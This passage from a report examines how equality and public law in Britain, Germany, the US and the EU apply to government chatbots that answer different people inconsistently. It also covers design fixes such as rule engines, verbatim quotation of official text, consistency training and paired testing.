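The Court of Appeal's opposing view has some force. The only difference between the companies was the OFT's error, and later questions from other companies had alerted the OFT to the problem while everyone could still appeal. It could have withdrawn the assurance then and treated them all equally. An authority that learns of a chatbot's error has a similar opportunity, but it has to find the people who received the wrong answer before they act on it.

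### Germany: no equality in an unlawful benefit

Germany's constitution does contain a general right to equal treatment, but German courts reach much the same result through the rule *keine Gleichheit im Unrecht*, "no equality in illegality". The Federal Administrative Court's *Übernahme in das Beamtenverhältnis auf Probe* (2013) applied it to a teacher whom the state had refused to make a civil servant because severe obesity increased her risk of illness. She objected that the authorities ignored the risks of smoking. The court replied that even if they did, they need not ignore other risks, because an unjustified practice does not entitle anyone else to the same treatment.

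Reimer (2017), in *Keine Gleichheit im Unrecht*, traces the idea in court decisions back to 1877 and explains that an authority can end unequal treatment either by treating one person better or by treating the other worse. If the better treatment is unlawful, only the second option remains, so a claimant could at most ask that the other person lose the benefit. Even this is rarely possible in practice because, as Bangel notes in *Gleichheit im Unrecht*, the disappointed person normally has no right to challenge a favour granted to somebody else.

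Bangel, whose view is in the minority, considers this unsatisfactory and treats the rule as a rule of thumb. Equality and legality have the same rank in the German constitution, so he would have courts weigh them in each case. Legality would usually outweigh equality, but a claim might succeed if an authority, without any plan, enforced the law against one person and went on ignoring it for everyone else.

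### Two landlords

Suppose a landlord gave his sister a house because of a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat, and HMRC made an exception and let him off the £23,000 in capital gains tax. Another landlord with the same gain worded his question differently, read the correct answer and gave his house away anyway, so he owes the full amount. If he claimed the same treatment, he would almost certainly lose under *Gallaher* because he knew about the tax when he made the gift. In Germany he would lose because the law contains no such exemption.

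A third landlord who received the same wrong answer as the first and also acted on it would have a better case. HMRC would need a rational reason to honour the answer for one and not the other. Poor evidence might be such a reason, for instance if the third landlord had kept no screenshot.

When the harsher of two answers is the mistaken one, the person who received it can rely on the rule itself and doesn't need to argue for equal treatment. The obstacle is usually a missed deadline. Somebody else's timely claim does not extend that deadline, unless the authority has discretion to accept late claims and uses it irrationally.

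All three landlords might also complain that nobody had a reason to give them different answers. But *Gallaher* was about a decision that officials made, and no official decided how the chatbot would answer each landlord. Officials did decide to offer a system whose answers vary, and a court would probably find that decision rational if most of the answers were right and people could check them elsewhere.

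### When a group gets worse answers

Different law applies to a pattern of worse answers for one group. The experiments on this found small and inconsistent differences between women and men, and a much clearer gap between English and Spanish. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers both services to the public and public functions, so it applies to a government chatbot even if its answers have no legal effect. The protected characteristics include age, disability, religion, sex and race, which includes nationality and ethnic origin. They do not include education, income or reading ability.

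Under section 19 of the act, a claim of indirect discrimination has four parts:

- The authority applies the same practice to everyone.
- The practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage.
- It puts the claimant at that disadvantage.
- The authority cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

A benefits chatbot might leave the deadline out of 10% of its answers to people who write fluent English and 25% of its answers to people who learned English as adults. Because the second group consists largely of people born abroad, this may be indirect race discrimination, whatever the officials intended. The claimant doesn't have to explain why the model behaves this way. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority candidates passed a civil service promotion test less than half as often as white candidates, and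 nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the candidates did not have to prove the reason. This matters for language models because even the developer often can't explain a particular answer.

The authority could reply that it has a legitimate aim, giving millions of people a quick answer, and that anyone who prefers a telephone helpline can use one. That defence would be much weaker if a cheap change, such as making the system search official pages before every answer, would have closed most of the gap.

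Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. An authority can't justify it unless the characteristic is age, and good motives are no defence. If a chatbot gave a harsher answer only because the user mentioned being a woman, that might well be direct discrimination. Giving worse answers to people who write in a dialect looks more like indirect discrimination, since people of any race can write in it.

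It would be hard to prove that a particular bad answer was due to the user's sex. An expert could rerun the conversation 200 times as the woman wrote it and 200 times with "mother" changed to "father". If the deadline were missing from 60 answers in the first set and 20 in the second, the word would account for roughly 40 of the 60 omissions, and a judge could conclude that it probably caused the one in her answer. This argument works only if the difference being tested at least roughly doubles the rate of bad answers. In the American voting study, 45% of Spanish answers and 29% of English ones were wrong or incomplete, so language would account for only about a third of the bad Spanish answers. Gaps of two or three percentage points would not be enough to prove an individual's case.

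### Bridges and the duty to look for bias

Most users can't run such tests and have no reason to suspect a problem. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) ask whether the government or the person affected should have to test an official algorithm for discrimination. The Court of Appeal put much of this burden on the government in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020).

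South Wales Police ran a trial of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the trial in *Bridges v South Wales Police*. The police had used the system 70 times and scanned him twice, once at a protest (Goulding, 2021). Part of his case concerned the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act, which requires authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Facial recognition software was known to misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often in some cases, but the manufacturer would not reveal what data it had used to train this system.

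The High Court found no breach, partly because the police had no evidence of bias when the trial began. The Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning because the police had a duty to look for such evidence. They broke the law by never trying to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable bias, and a supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse them. The judges did not find that the software was biased. The Law Gazette reported that the breach was continuing at the time of the ruling.

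The duty concerns how an authority makes decisions, not what it decides. Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, reports that the court still thought it important because a good process tends to produce better decisions and makes authorities accountable to the public. The duty also makes authorities think about policies that look neutral but may affect one group more than another, such as a chatbot open to everyone on the same terms.

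A department could test a chatbot more easily than the police could test their cameras, because it can send matched questions and compare the answers without needing the supplier's training data. With about 700 questions in each of two styles, it would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. GDS has published no such comparison for GOV.UK Chat. A court might expect less of an information service than of police surveillance, since the duty depends on the circumstances, but after *Bridges* it would be a poor defence to rely on the supplier's assurance that the chatbot was fair.

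A department might still comply with section 149 if it tested its chatbot, found a gap and thought carefully before leaving the chatbot in service. Anyone challenging the gap would then have to claim indirect discrimination. A successful claim under section 149 also brings no compensation, only a ruling that the authority acted unlawfully and perhaps an order to reconsider.

### When the same words are unequal

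Giving everyone identical text, as the scripted American tools do, avoids different answers but can put a group at a disadvantage. After Alabama made English its official language in 1990, it offered its written driving test only in English. Every applicant saw the same questions, but Martha Sandoval, who spoke little English, couldn't read them and so couldn't show whether she knew the rules of the road.

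A translation or a large-print version changes only the style of an answer, so that the same commitments reach another reader. Equality law often requires such changes. Under section 20 of the Equality Act, providers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which can include supplying information in an accessible format, and must plan for this before anyone asks. A blind person may need text that works with a screen reader, and someone with a learning disability may need an easy-read version.

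An adjustment can create a new inequality if it leaves out a commitment, as the easy-read leaflet on winter fuel payments leaves out the opt-out. A better leaflet would add one short sentence: "You can ask us not to pay you."

The Equality Act contains no general right to a translation, though refusing one may in some cases be indirect race discrimination. Separate legislation requires many public bodies to offer services in Welsh. The table shows how the act would probably apply to some common differences between answers.

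| Why one person's answer differs | Likely position under the Equality Act |
|---|---|
| It is in an accessible format, with the same commitments | Often required for disabled people |
| It lacks a condition because the person wrote in halting English | Possibly indirect race discrimination |
| It is harsher because the person mentioned being a woman | Possibly direct sex discrimination |
| It is vaguer because the person has little schooling | Usually no claim, unless age, disability or race is involved |
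| It is wrong by chance | No discrimination |

### The United States: proof of intent

A claimant must prove much more under American law. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds every level of government, but in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the US Supreme Court held that a racially disproportionate effect does not violate it without discriminatory intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) the Court added that officials must have chosen a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. An agency that knew its chatbot served Spanish speakers badly, but didn't fix it because repairs were expensive, would therefore probably not violate the Constitution. A hidden instruction to give Spanish speakers less information would be strong evidence of intent if someone found it.

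Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. It can therefore cover a chatbot run by a state or a city, but not America.gov, which the federal government runs. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI went further than the statute and also banned methods that had a discriminatory effect. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), Sandoval had won in the lower courts under these regulations, but the Supreme Court held that private people could not sue under them, which left enforcement to the agencies that provide the money.

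The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its own version on 10 December 2025 and said it would no longer pursue recipients of its funds over unintentional effects. The Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change on 11 June 2026. The Department of Justice argues that Congress banned only intentional discrimination, and that fear of liability pushes organisations to count people by race and treat them differently to even out results. This objection is less persuasive for chatbots, because an operator can make answers to plainly worded or Spanish questions more complete without knowing or considering anyone's race.

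### Language access since 2025

On 1 March 2025, President Trump made English the official language and revoked a 2000 executive order requiring federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. His order did not require agencies to stop any service. The Department of Justice withdrew its guidance for recipients of federal money on 15 April, according to Harvard EELP's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025).

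The old guidance had a sensible four-factor test. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* lists the factors as how many people with limited English a programme served, how often they used it, how important the service was, and what resources were available to pay for translation. Generative AI makes translation far cheaper, so under this test an organisation would have found it harder to cite cost as a reason not to translate.

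In July 2025 the attorney general, Pamela Bondi, issued a memo to all federal agencies, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). It distinguishes limited English from national origin, and the Washington Examiner reported that a claim of disguised discrimination would need direct evidence of intent. The Justice Department's notice *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) says the department also suspended its language access website. Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’* reports that the guidance urged agencies to cut "non-essential" language services but supported AI translation. Spanish speakers could therefore get more translated text than before, with fewer people checking it.

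Parts of the law are in dispute. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* argues that the order and memo bind only federal agencies and leave the duties of states and other recipients unchanged. It predates the December change to the Title VI regulations. In *Letter to President Trump and DOJ*, Chu, Meng and Vargas (2025) accuse the attorney general of falsely claiming that the courts have overturned *Lau v. Nichols*. In that 1974 case, the Supreme Court ruled against San Francisco's schools for teaching Chinese-speaking pupils in English without any help. The three members of Congress maintain that discrimination against people with limited English can still be unlawful.

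Executive orders cannot repeal statutes. Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act requires election offices in areas with large language minorities to provide voting information in those languages, and an official election chatbot there would presumably have to do the same. The Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make their technology accessible to disabled people, so a blind user of America.gov has a firmer legal claim to a usable answer than a Spanish speaker does.

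### The European Union

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees equality before the law in Article 20 and bans discrimination, including on grounds of language, in Article 21. But the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. A Polish worker who asks a German office about family benefits under EU rules may be able to rely on it, while a resident asking about a purely local tax cannot. The Charter also does not entitle people to a benefit because someone else received it by mistake. Reimer cites a commentary that applies the German rule on unlawful benefits to Article 20.

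A 2000 EU directive also forbids indirect discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in social security and public services. As in Britain, a claimant does not have to prove intent. People who write to EU institutions in an official EU language have a right to a reply in that language, but the Charter does not extend this right to national tax or benefits offices.

The AI Act of 2024 does little about unequal answers from a chatbot that only gives information. Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Much heavier duties apply to systems that authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. These duties include examining training data for bias and, for public bodies, assessing the effect on fundamental rights. The original act set the same date for them,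 but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

A chatbot that explains the conditions for housing benefit probably falls outside this category. One that asks for a person's rent and income and then replies "you qualify" is harder to classify, even if an official makes the final decision. If an EU government built an assistant that also filled in forms, as Britain and the United States plan to do, and it judged eligibility along the way, the government would struggle to argue that the assistant only gave information.

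## Fixing the answer before wording it: rule engines, official text and training for consistency

Legal remedies help few people and come after the harm, so agencies have good reason to prevent wrong answers. In an ordinary chatbot, a language model works out what the rule requires and words the answer in a single step. An agency can instead use coded rules to work out the result, or have software copy the crucial sentence from the official page. It can also let the model do both but train it to give the same information however people phrase their questions.

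### Coded rules that reach the result

*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish design in which the model does not determine what the law requires. Experts first turn a guideline into a graph. Each node is a step, such as answering a question or setting a deadline, and the links show which steps must come first, which become compulsory and which no longer apply. Software called a rule engine then runs the graph and tracks each case.

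The prototype covers an 11-page guideline for people who had been in close contact with someone infected with Covid-19. A conversation runs as follows:

1. The engine selects an open question, such as whether the user lives with the infected person.
2. The user picks an option or types a reply.
3. A language model turns the typed reply into one of the allowed answers. For example, it reads "No way, it is my neighbor" as "No".
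4. The software checks that the answer has the right form, such as a date where the question needs one. If the reply also seems to answer a later question, the software asks the user to confirm this.
5. The engine records the answer and moves on, until no compulsory steps remain and it can give the result.

If the model extracts the same facts from two people's replies, they get the same result, and the engine cannot skip a condition that is in the graph. A person's writing style can therefore change the result only if it leads the model to misread a fact. Suppose a pensioner types "33k pension and a bit of savings interest" and the model records a total income of £33,000. The engine accepts this as a valid number and reports that she keeps her winter fuel payment. The prototype shows the recorded facts under each reply and lets users correct them, but she can catch this error only if she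 knows that interest counts as income.

Chalkidis and colleagues report no test results, so their prototype shows that such a system can be built, but not that it gives better answers. They plan to test it on invented cases reviewed by case workers, because privacy and legal concerns rule out using real conversations.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested a similar engine, which their own company makes, on 225 scenarios they wrote about rules with nested exceptions, including two British immigration requirements. The engine got every scenario right, but this was almost inevitable because the answer key came from the same coded rules. On an invented law about certifying spacecraft, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 scenarios right in March 2026, and all seven errors were wrongful refusals. A prompt designed to fix this reduced the wrongful refusals to four but produced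 20 wrongful approvals.

By April, the same model got only about 1.5% of these scenarios wrong, although its name had not changed. The engine's main advantage may therefore be that its results change only when someone edits the rules. The engine was also more accurate than three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks. This is better evidence of accuracy because other people wrote the cases.

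### The cost of coding the law

Someone has to code each rule and update it whenever the law changes. According to Chalkidis and colleagues, their graphs become hard to manage beyond 20 to 30 steps, and the Danish guideline on grants for disabled students alone is 21 pages long. A coding mistake also affects everyone in the same position. If the coder worked from the GOV.UK page on winter fuel payments, the engine would wrongly tell people on the five exempt benefits to repay.

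Language models can help turn policy into code. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports 2024 experiments with food assistance and Medicaid rules from seven American states, in which the models helped but complex rules still required outside knowledge and human oversight. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) had a model code a one-sentence rule requiring a receipt for claims above 500 francs, a much easier task than coding a tax statute. All five attempts eventually passed six hidden test cases, though two attempts needed a correction first.

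Some rules also need judgment. An engine can compare an income with £35,000, but it cannot determine whether the cost of an MBA is deductible or whether private use of a company car is "merely incidental". If the coder turns such a question into a yes-or-no button, the user has to make the legal judgment, as the swimmer's parents did with the American tax tool. It is better for the engine to refer the case to an official.

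*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tests a system that can refuse in this way. A model translates a taxpayer's facts into a logic program, a solver computes the result, and the system declines to answer if its checks fail. The paper estimates that, with these refusals, the expected cost of using the system could be less than 20% of what an average American pays to file taxes, although the people it turns away still need help from someone else.

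For easy questions, a rule engine may not be worth the expense. In one simple test by Handschuh and colleagues, a model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost less than half as much as the combined system.

### Asking for missing facts

Coded rules also make it easier to tell which facts are missing. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, had GPT-4o write a short program for each of 82 benefits available in New York City. Each program starts with no facts about the user. Whenever it needs one, it pauses while a model asks the user, then continues with the reply.

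This method scored an F1 of 55.6 for identifying the right benefits, compared with 35.7 when GPT-4o reasoned through the conversation alone. Both asked about 16 questions per conversation. A score of 55.6 is still poor, partly because an error in a generated program affected every conversation that used that program. An official could check the programs before release.

The programs also could not handle "I don't know" as an input. An engine can do so by treating the fact as unknown instead of assuming it is zero. It could then give a woman with a £33,000 pension the answer "You keep the payment if your other taxable income is £2,000 or less", which is faithful even if she doesn't know how much interest she earned.

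*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models find out what they need to know without coded rules to guide them. In 240 conversations, another model played someone looking for help from Indiana's social services. The model under test had to learn the person's needs, location, available times, documents and eligibility, then search 3,971 services and recommend the right ones.

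The best model recommended the right services in 67.5% of conversations, but even the model that recorded requirements best got all of them right in only 38.75%. The models often found the right service without having all the facts. This may do little harm when someone is looking for a food bank, but in a question about eligibility, the missing fact may reverse the answer.

The models did worst with simulated people who contradicted themselves, for instance by saying at one point that Thursday morning suited them and at another that it didn't. No model recorded all the requirements correctly in more than 15% of these conversations, although the simulated person would have given the true answer if asked to clarify. Real people may be easier or harder to interview. An agency that relies on a model to ask the questions should at least show users the facts on which the answer is based.

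### Quoting the official sentence

An agency can avoid rewording the crucial sentence by quoting it. In one design from Handschuh and colleagues' catalogue, software splits an official text into numbered passages. The model reads the question and returns only the numbers of the relevant passages, and the software displays those passages word for word. The software rejects any number the model invents.

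For amounts, the model instead writes the words before and after a gap without seeing the amount, and the software fills the gap. The software rejects the model's words if they contain a digit, so a made-up figure such as "£300" cannot appear beside the right one. But the words around the gap can still be wrong. For example, "You will not have to repay" followed by a correct "£200" would pass the check even if the person does have to repay it.

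Handschuh and colleagues have not measured how well this design works, and their examples from other developers are hackathon prototypes. One prototype, which writes civil emergency alerts, uses a weaker version of the design that lets the model see the facts. The official hazard term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the same model translated freely. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a stricter open-source system, VerbatimRAG, that returns only text copied from its sources.

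Software can also enforce exact quotations inside an otherwise freely worded answer. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model writes an opening bracket to start a quotation. The software then allows only tokens that continue a passage in the source or close the quotation. In tests on small models, 98% to 100% of quotations were exact. Without this constraint, as few as 37% were exact in one of the medical tests.

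An exact quotation can still mislead because the model may end it at any point. For example, it could quote "will take your Winter Fuel Payment back" and leave out the income test. Displaying whole passages is safer, provided that each rule is in the same passage as its exceptions. Even a complete passage repeats any errors or omissions on the official page.

People may also misunderstand the official words. A pensioner who reads "total income" may wrongly count her ISA interest, so she needs an explanation, which the model can get wrong. For example, it could quote the £35,000 rule correctly and then add, "so you're fine with a £33,000 pension", even though her other income could take her over the limit.

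A second model can check the explanation by listing the facts it finds in the finished answer, which software then compares with the intended facts. In one hackathon project that Handschuh and colleagues cite, 4.6% of 2,078 instructions had a changed meaning, and a second reader reduced that share to 0.2%. The check works only if the agency already knows what the answer should say.

### Training a model to be consistent

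In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) tried to make the model itself more consistent. They used pairs of questions about jobs and investments that differed only in whether the person was male or female. In each training round, the model wrote three answers to each version, and a formula gave each answer a score, called a reward.

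Group relative policy optimization, a method first used to train models in mathematics, compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If three answers have rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.2, so their advantages are +1, 0 and −1. Training then makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the third less likely. Two limits keep each change small and stop the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

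The reward combines how informative the answers are with how similar they are across the two versions. Prabhune and colleagues estimate both from Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads over different symbols:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of the text taken up by symbol v. Higher entropy counts as more information, and a smaller entropy gap between the male and female versions counts as more consistency.

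This is a poor measure of meaning. "You must repay, not keep, the payment" and "You must keep, not repay, the payment" contain exactly the same symbols, so their entropy is identical and the formula would treat them as perfectly consistent.

| Questions | Entropy before (male / female) | p before | Entropy after (male / female) | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4.56 / 4.62 | 0.07 | 4.56 / 4.56 | 0.84 |
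| Investments | 4.35 / 4.56 | 0.16 | 4.45 / 4.48 | 0.72 |

Both gaps shrank, but neither was statistically significant before training, so there may have been little inconsistency to remove. Of the 51 individual questions reported, three had a significant gap before training and two afterwards, and chance alone would produce two or three. The team also used only one model, Llama 3.2 1B, which is very small.

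Even with a better reward, training makes inconsistent answers less likely but cannot rule them out. It can also make a model consistently wrong, so that it tells the woman with £36,000 that she keeps her payment, whatever style it answers in. An agency would do better to reward answers for matching the commitments in an approved answer. The training questions should also include pairs whose answers must differ, such as one about giving a house to a husband and one about giving it to a sister. Otherwise, the model may learn to ignore facts that matter.

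### A test with 300 pairs

An agency can test any of these systems from the outside. It could draw 300 real questions at random, remove personal details and write each one in two styles. One version might read, "I have a pension of £33,000 and £3,000 of savings interest. Will HMRC recover my Winter Fuel Payment?" and the other, "got 33k pension n 3k interest off my savings, do i have to give the heating money back". The agency would enter each version in a fresh conversation and fail the pair if the two answers differed in any commitment that matters to the person.

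Experts should list those commitments in advance, and people should check at least a sample of the grading. In *RADAR*, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) had two language models score the same 6,594 answers about government services from 0 to 10. The two scores were within one point of each other for only 48% of the answers.

A chatbot that told everyone to read GOV.UK would pass all 300 pairs. The agency therefore also needs pairs written in the same style that differ by one fact that changes the correct answer, such as an income of £35,000 versus £35,001, or a home in Leeds versus Glasgow. The chatbot passes each of these pairs only if both answers are right.

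Suppose none of the 300 style pairs fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The agency can therefore rule out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a lower one. A shortcut is the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials without a failure. Simpson and colleagues used the exact calculation to bound a success rate instead. After a model gave no correct answers in 70 attempts, they calculated that its success rate could still be as high as 4.19%.

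| Pairs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

At a million questions, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 people could have got a materially different answer by changing their style. The two answers in a failed pair can't both be faithful, so at least 5,000 of the million answers would be wrong. Errors that appear in both styles would add to that number. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still have about a 40% chance of passing all 300 pairs.

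The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the agency wrote ten pairs about each of 30 rules, one badly handled rule could cause ten failures, so the agency would learn less than it would from 300 unrelated pairs. Results for small groups are also less certain. If only 50 of the pairs compare English with Spanish and all of them pass, the failure rate for Spanish speakers could still be as high as about 6%.

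### Versions, records and corrections

A test result applies only to the version tested. Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's score on Simpson and colleagues' construction insurance scenarios rose from 96.6% to 100%, with the same prompt and no new version number. The next unannounced change could make answers worse. An agency should give each version of the system, including its coded rules, a number and a date, and repeat the test after its own changes and at regular intervals.

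Each answer could then carry a reference number linked to the version and the stored conversation. A user who later disputed a tax bill would not need a screenshot, as long as the agency kept the record for much longer than GDS's 12 months.

Stored records would also let an agency warn people it had misinformed. A rule engine makes this fairly easy, because officials can run the stored facts through the corrected rules and see whose result changes. With generated answers, they would have to search the text of past conversations and would probably miss some of the people affected. The notice should state what was wrong, give the correct rule and explain what the person can still do. If Beth had received such a notice within 12 months of the chatbot's wrong "no", she would have lost nothing, because the agency would have backdated her claim.

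Many users are anonymous, so an agency can't write to them when it corrects an answer. It could publish a page where people enter their reference number to see any correction, but someone who received a confident wrong answer has little reason to look.

Keeping these records puts people's privacy at risk. Toles and colleagues note that eligibility for benefits can depend on income, drug use, domestic violence or HIV status. A store of such conversations would be valuable to hackers and tempting to other departments. If people fear that the tax office will read what they type, they may leave out facts the answer depends on.

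An agency could reduce the risk by keeping only the facts it used, the version and the result. But if the model misread what a pensioner typed, her original words are the only proof. As a compromise, the agency could give her a digitally signed copy of the whole conversation, which she could later show to be genuine, and delete its own copy of her words after a year. She would then have to keep her copy for years, in case an answer she had no reason to doubt turned out to be wrong.
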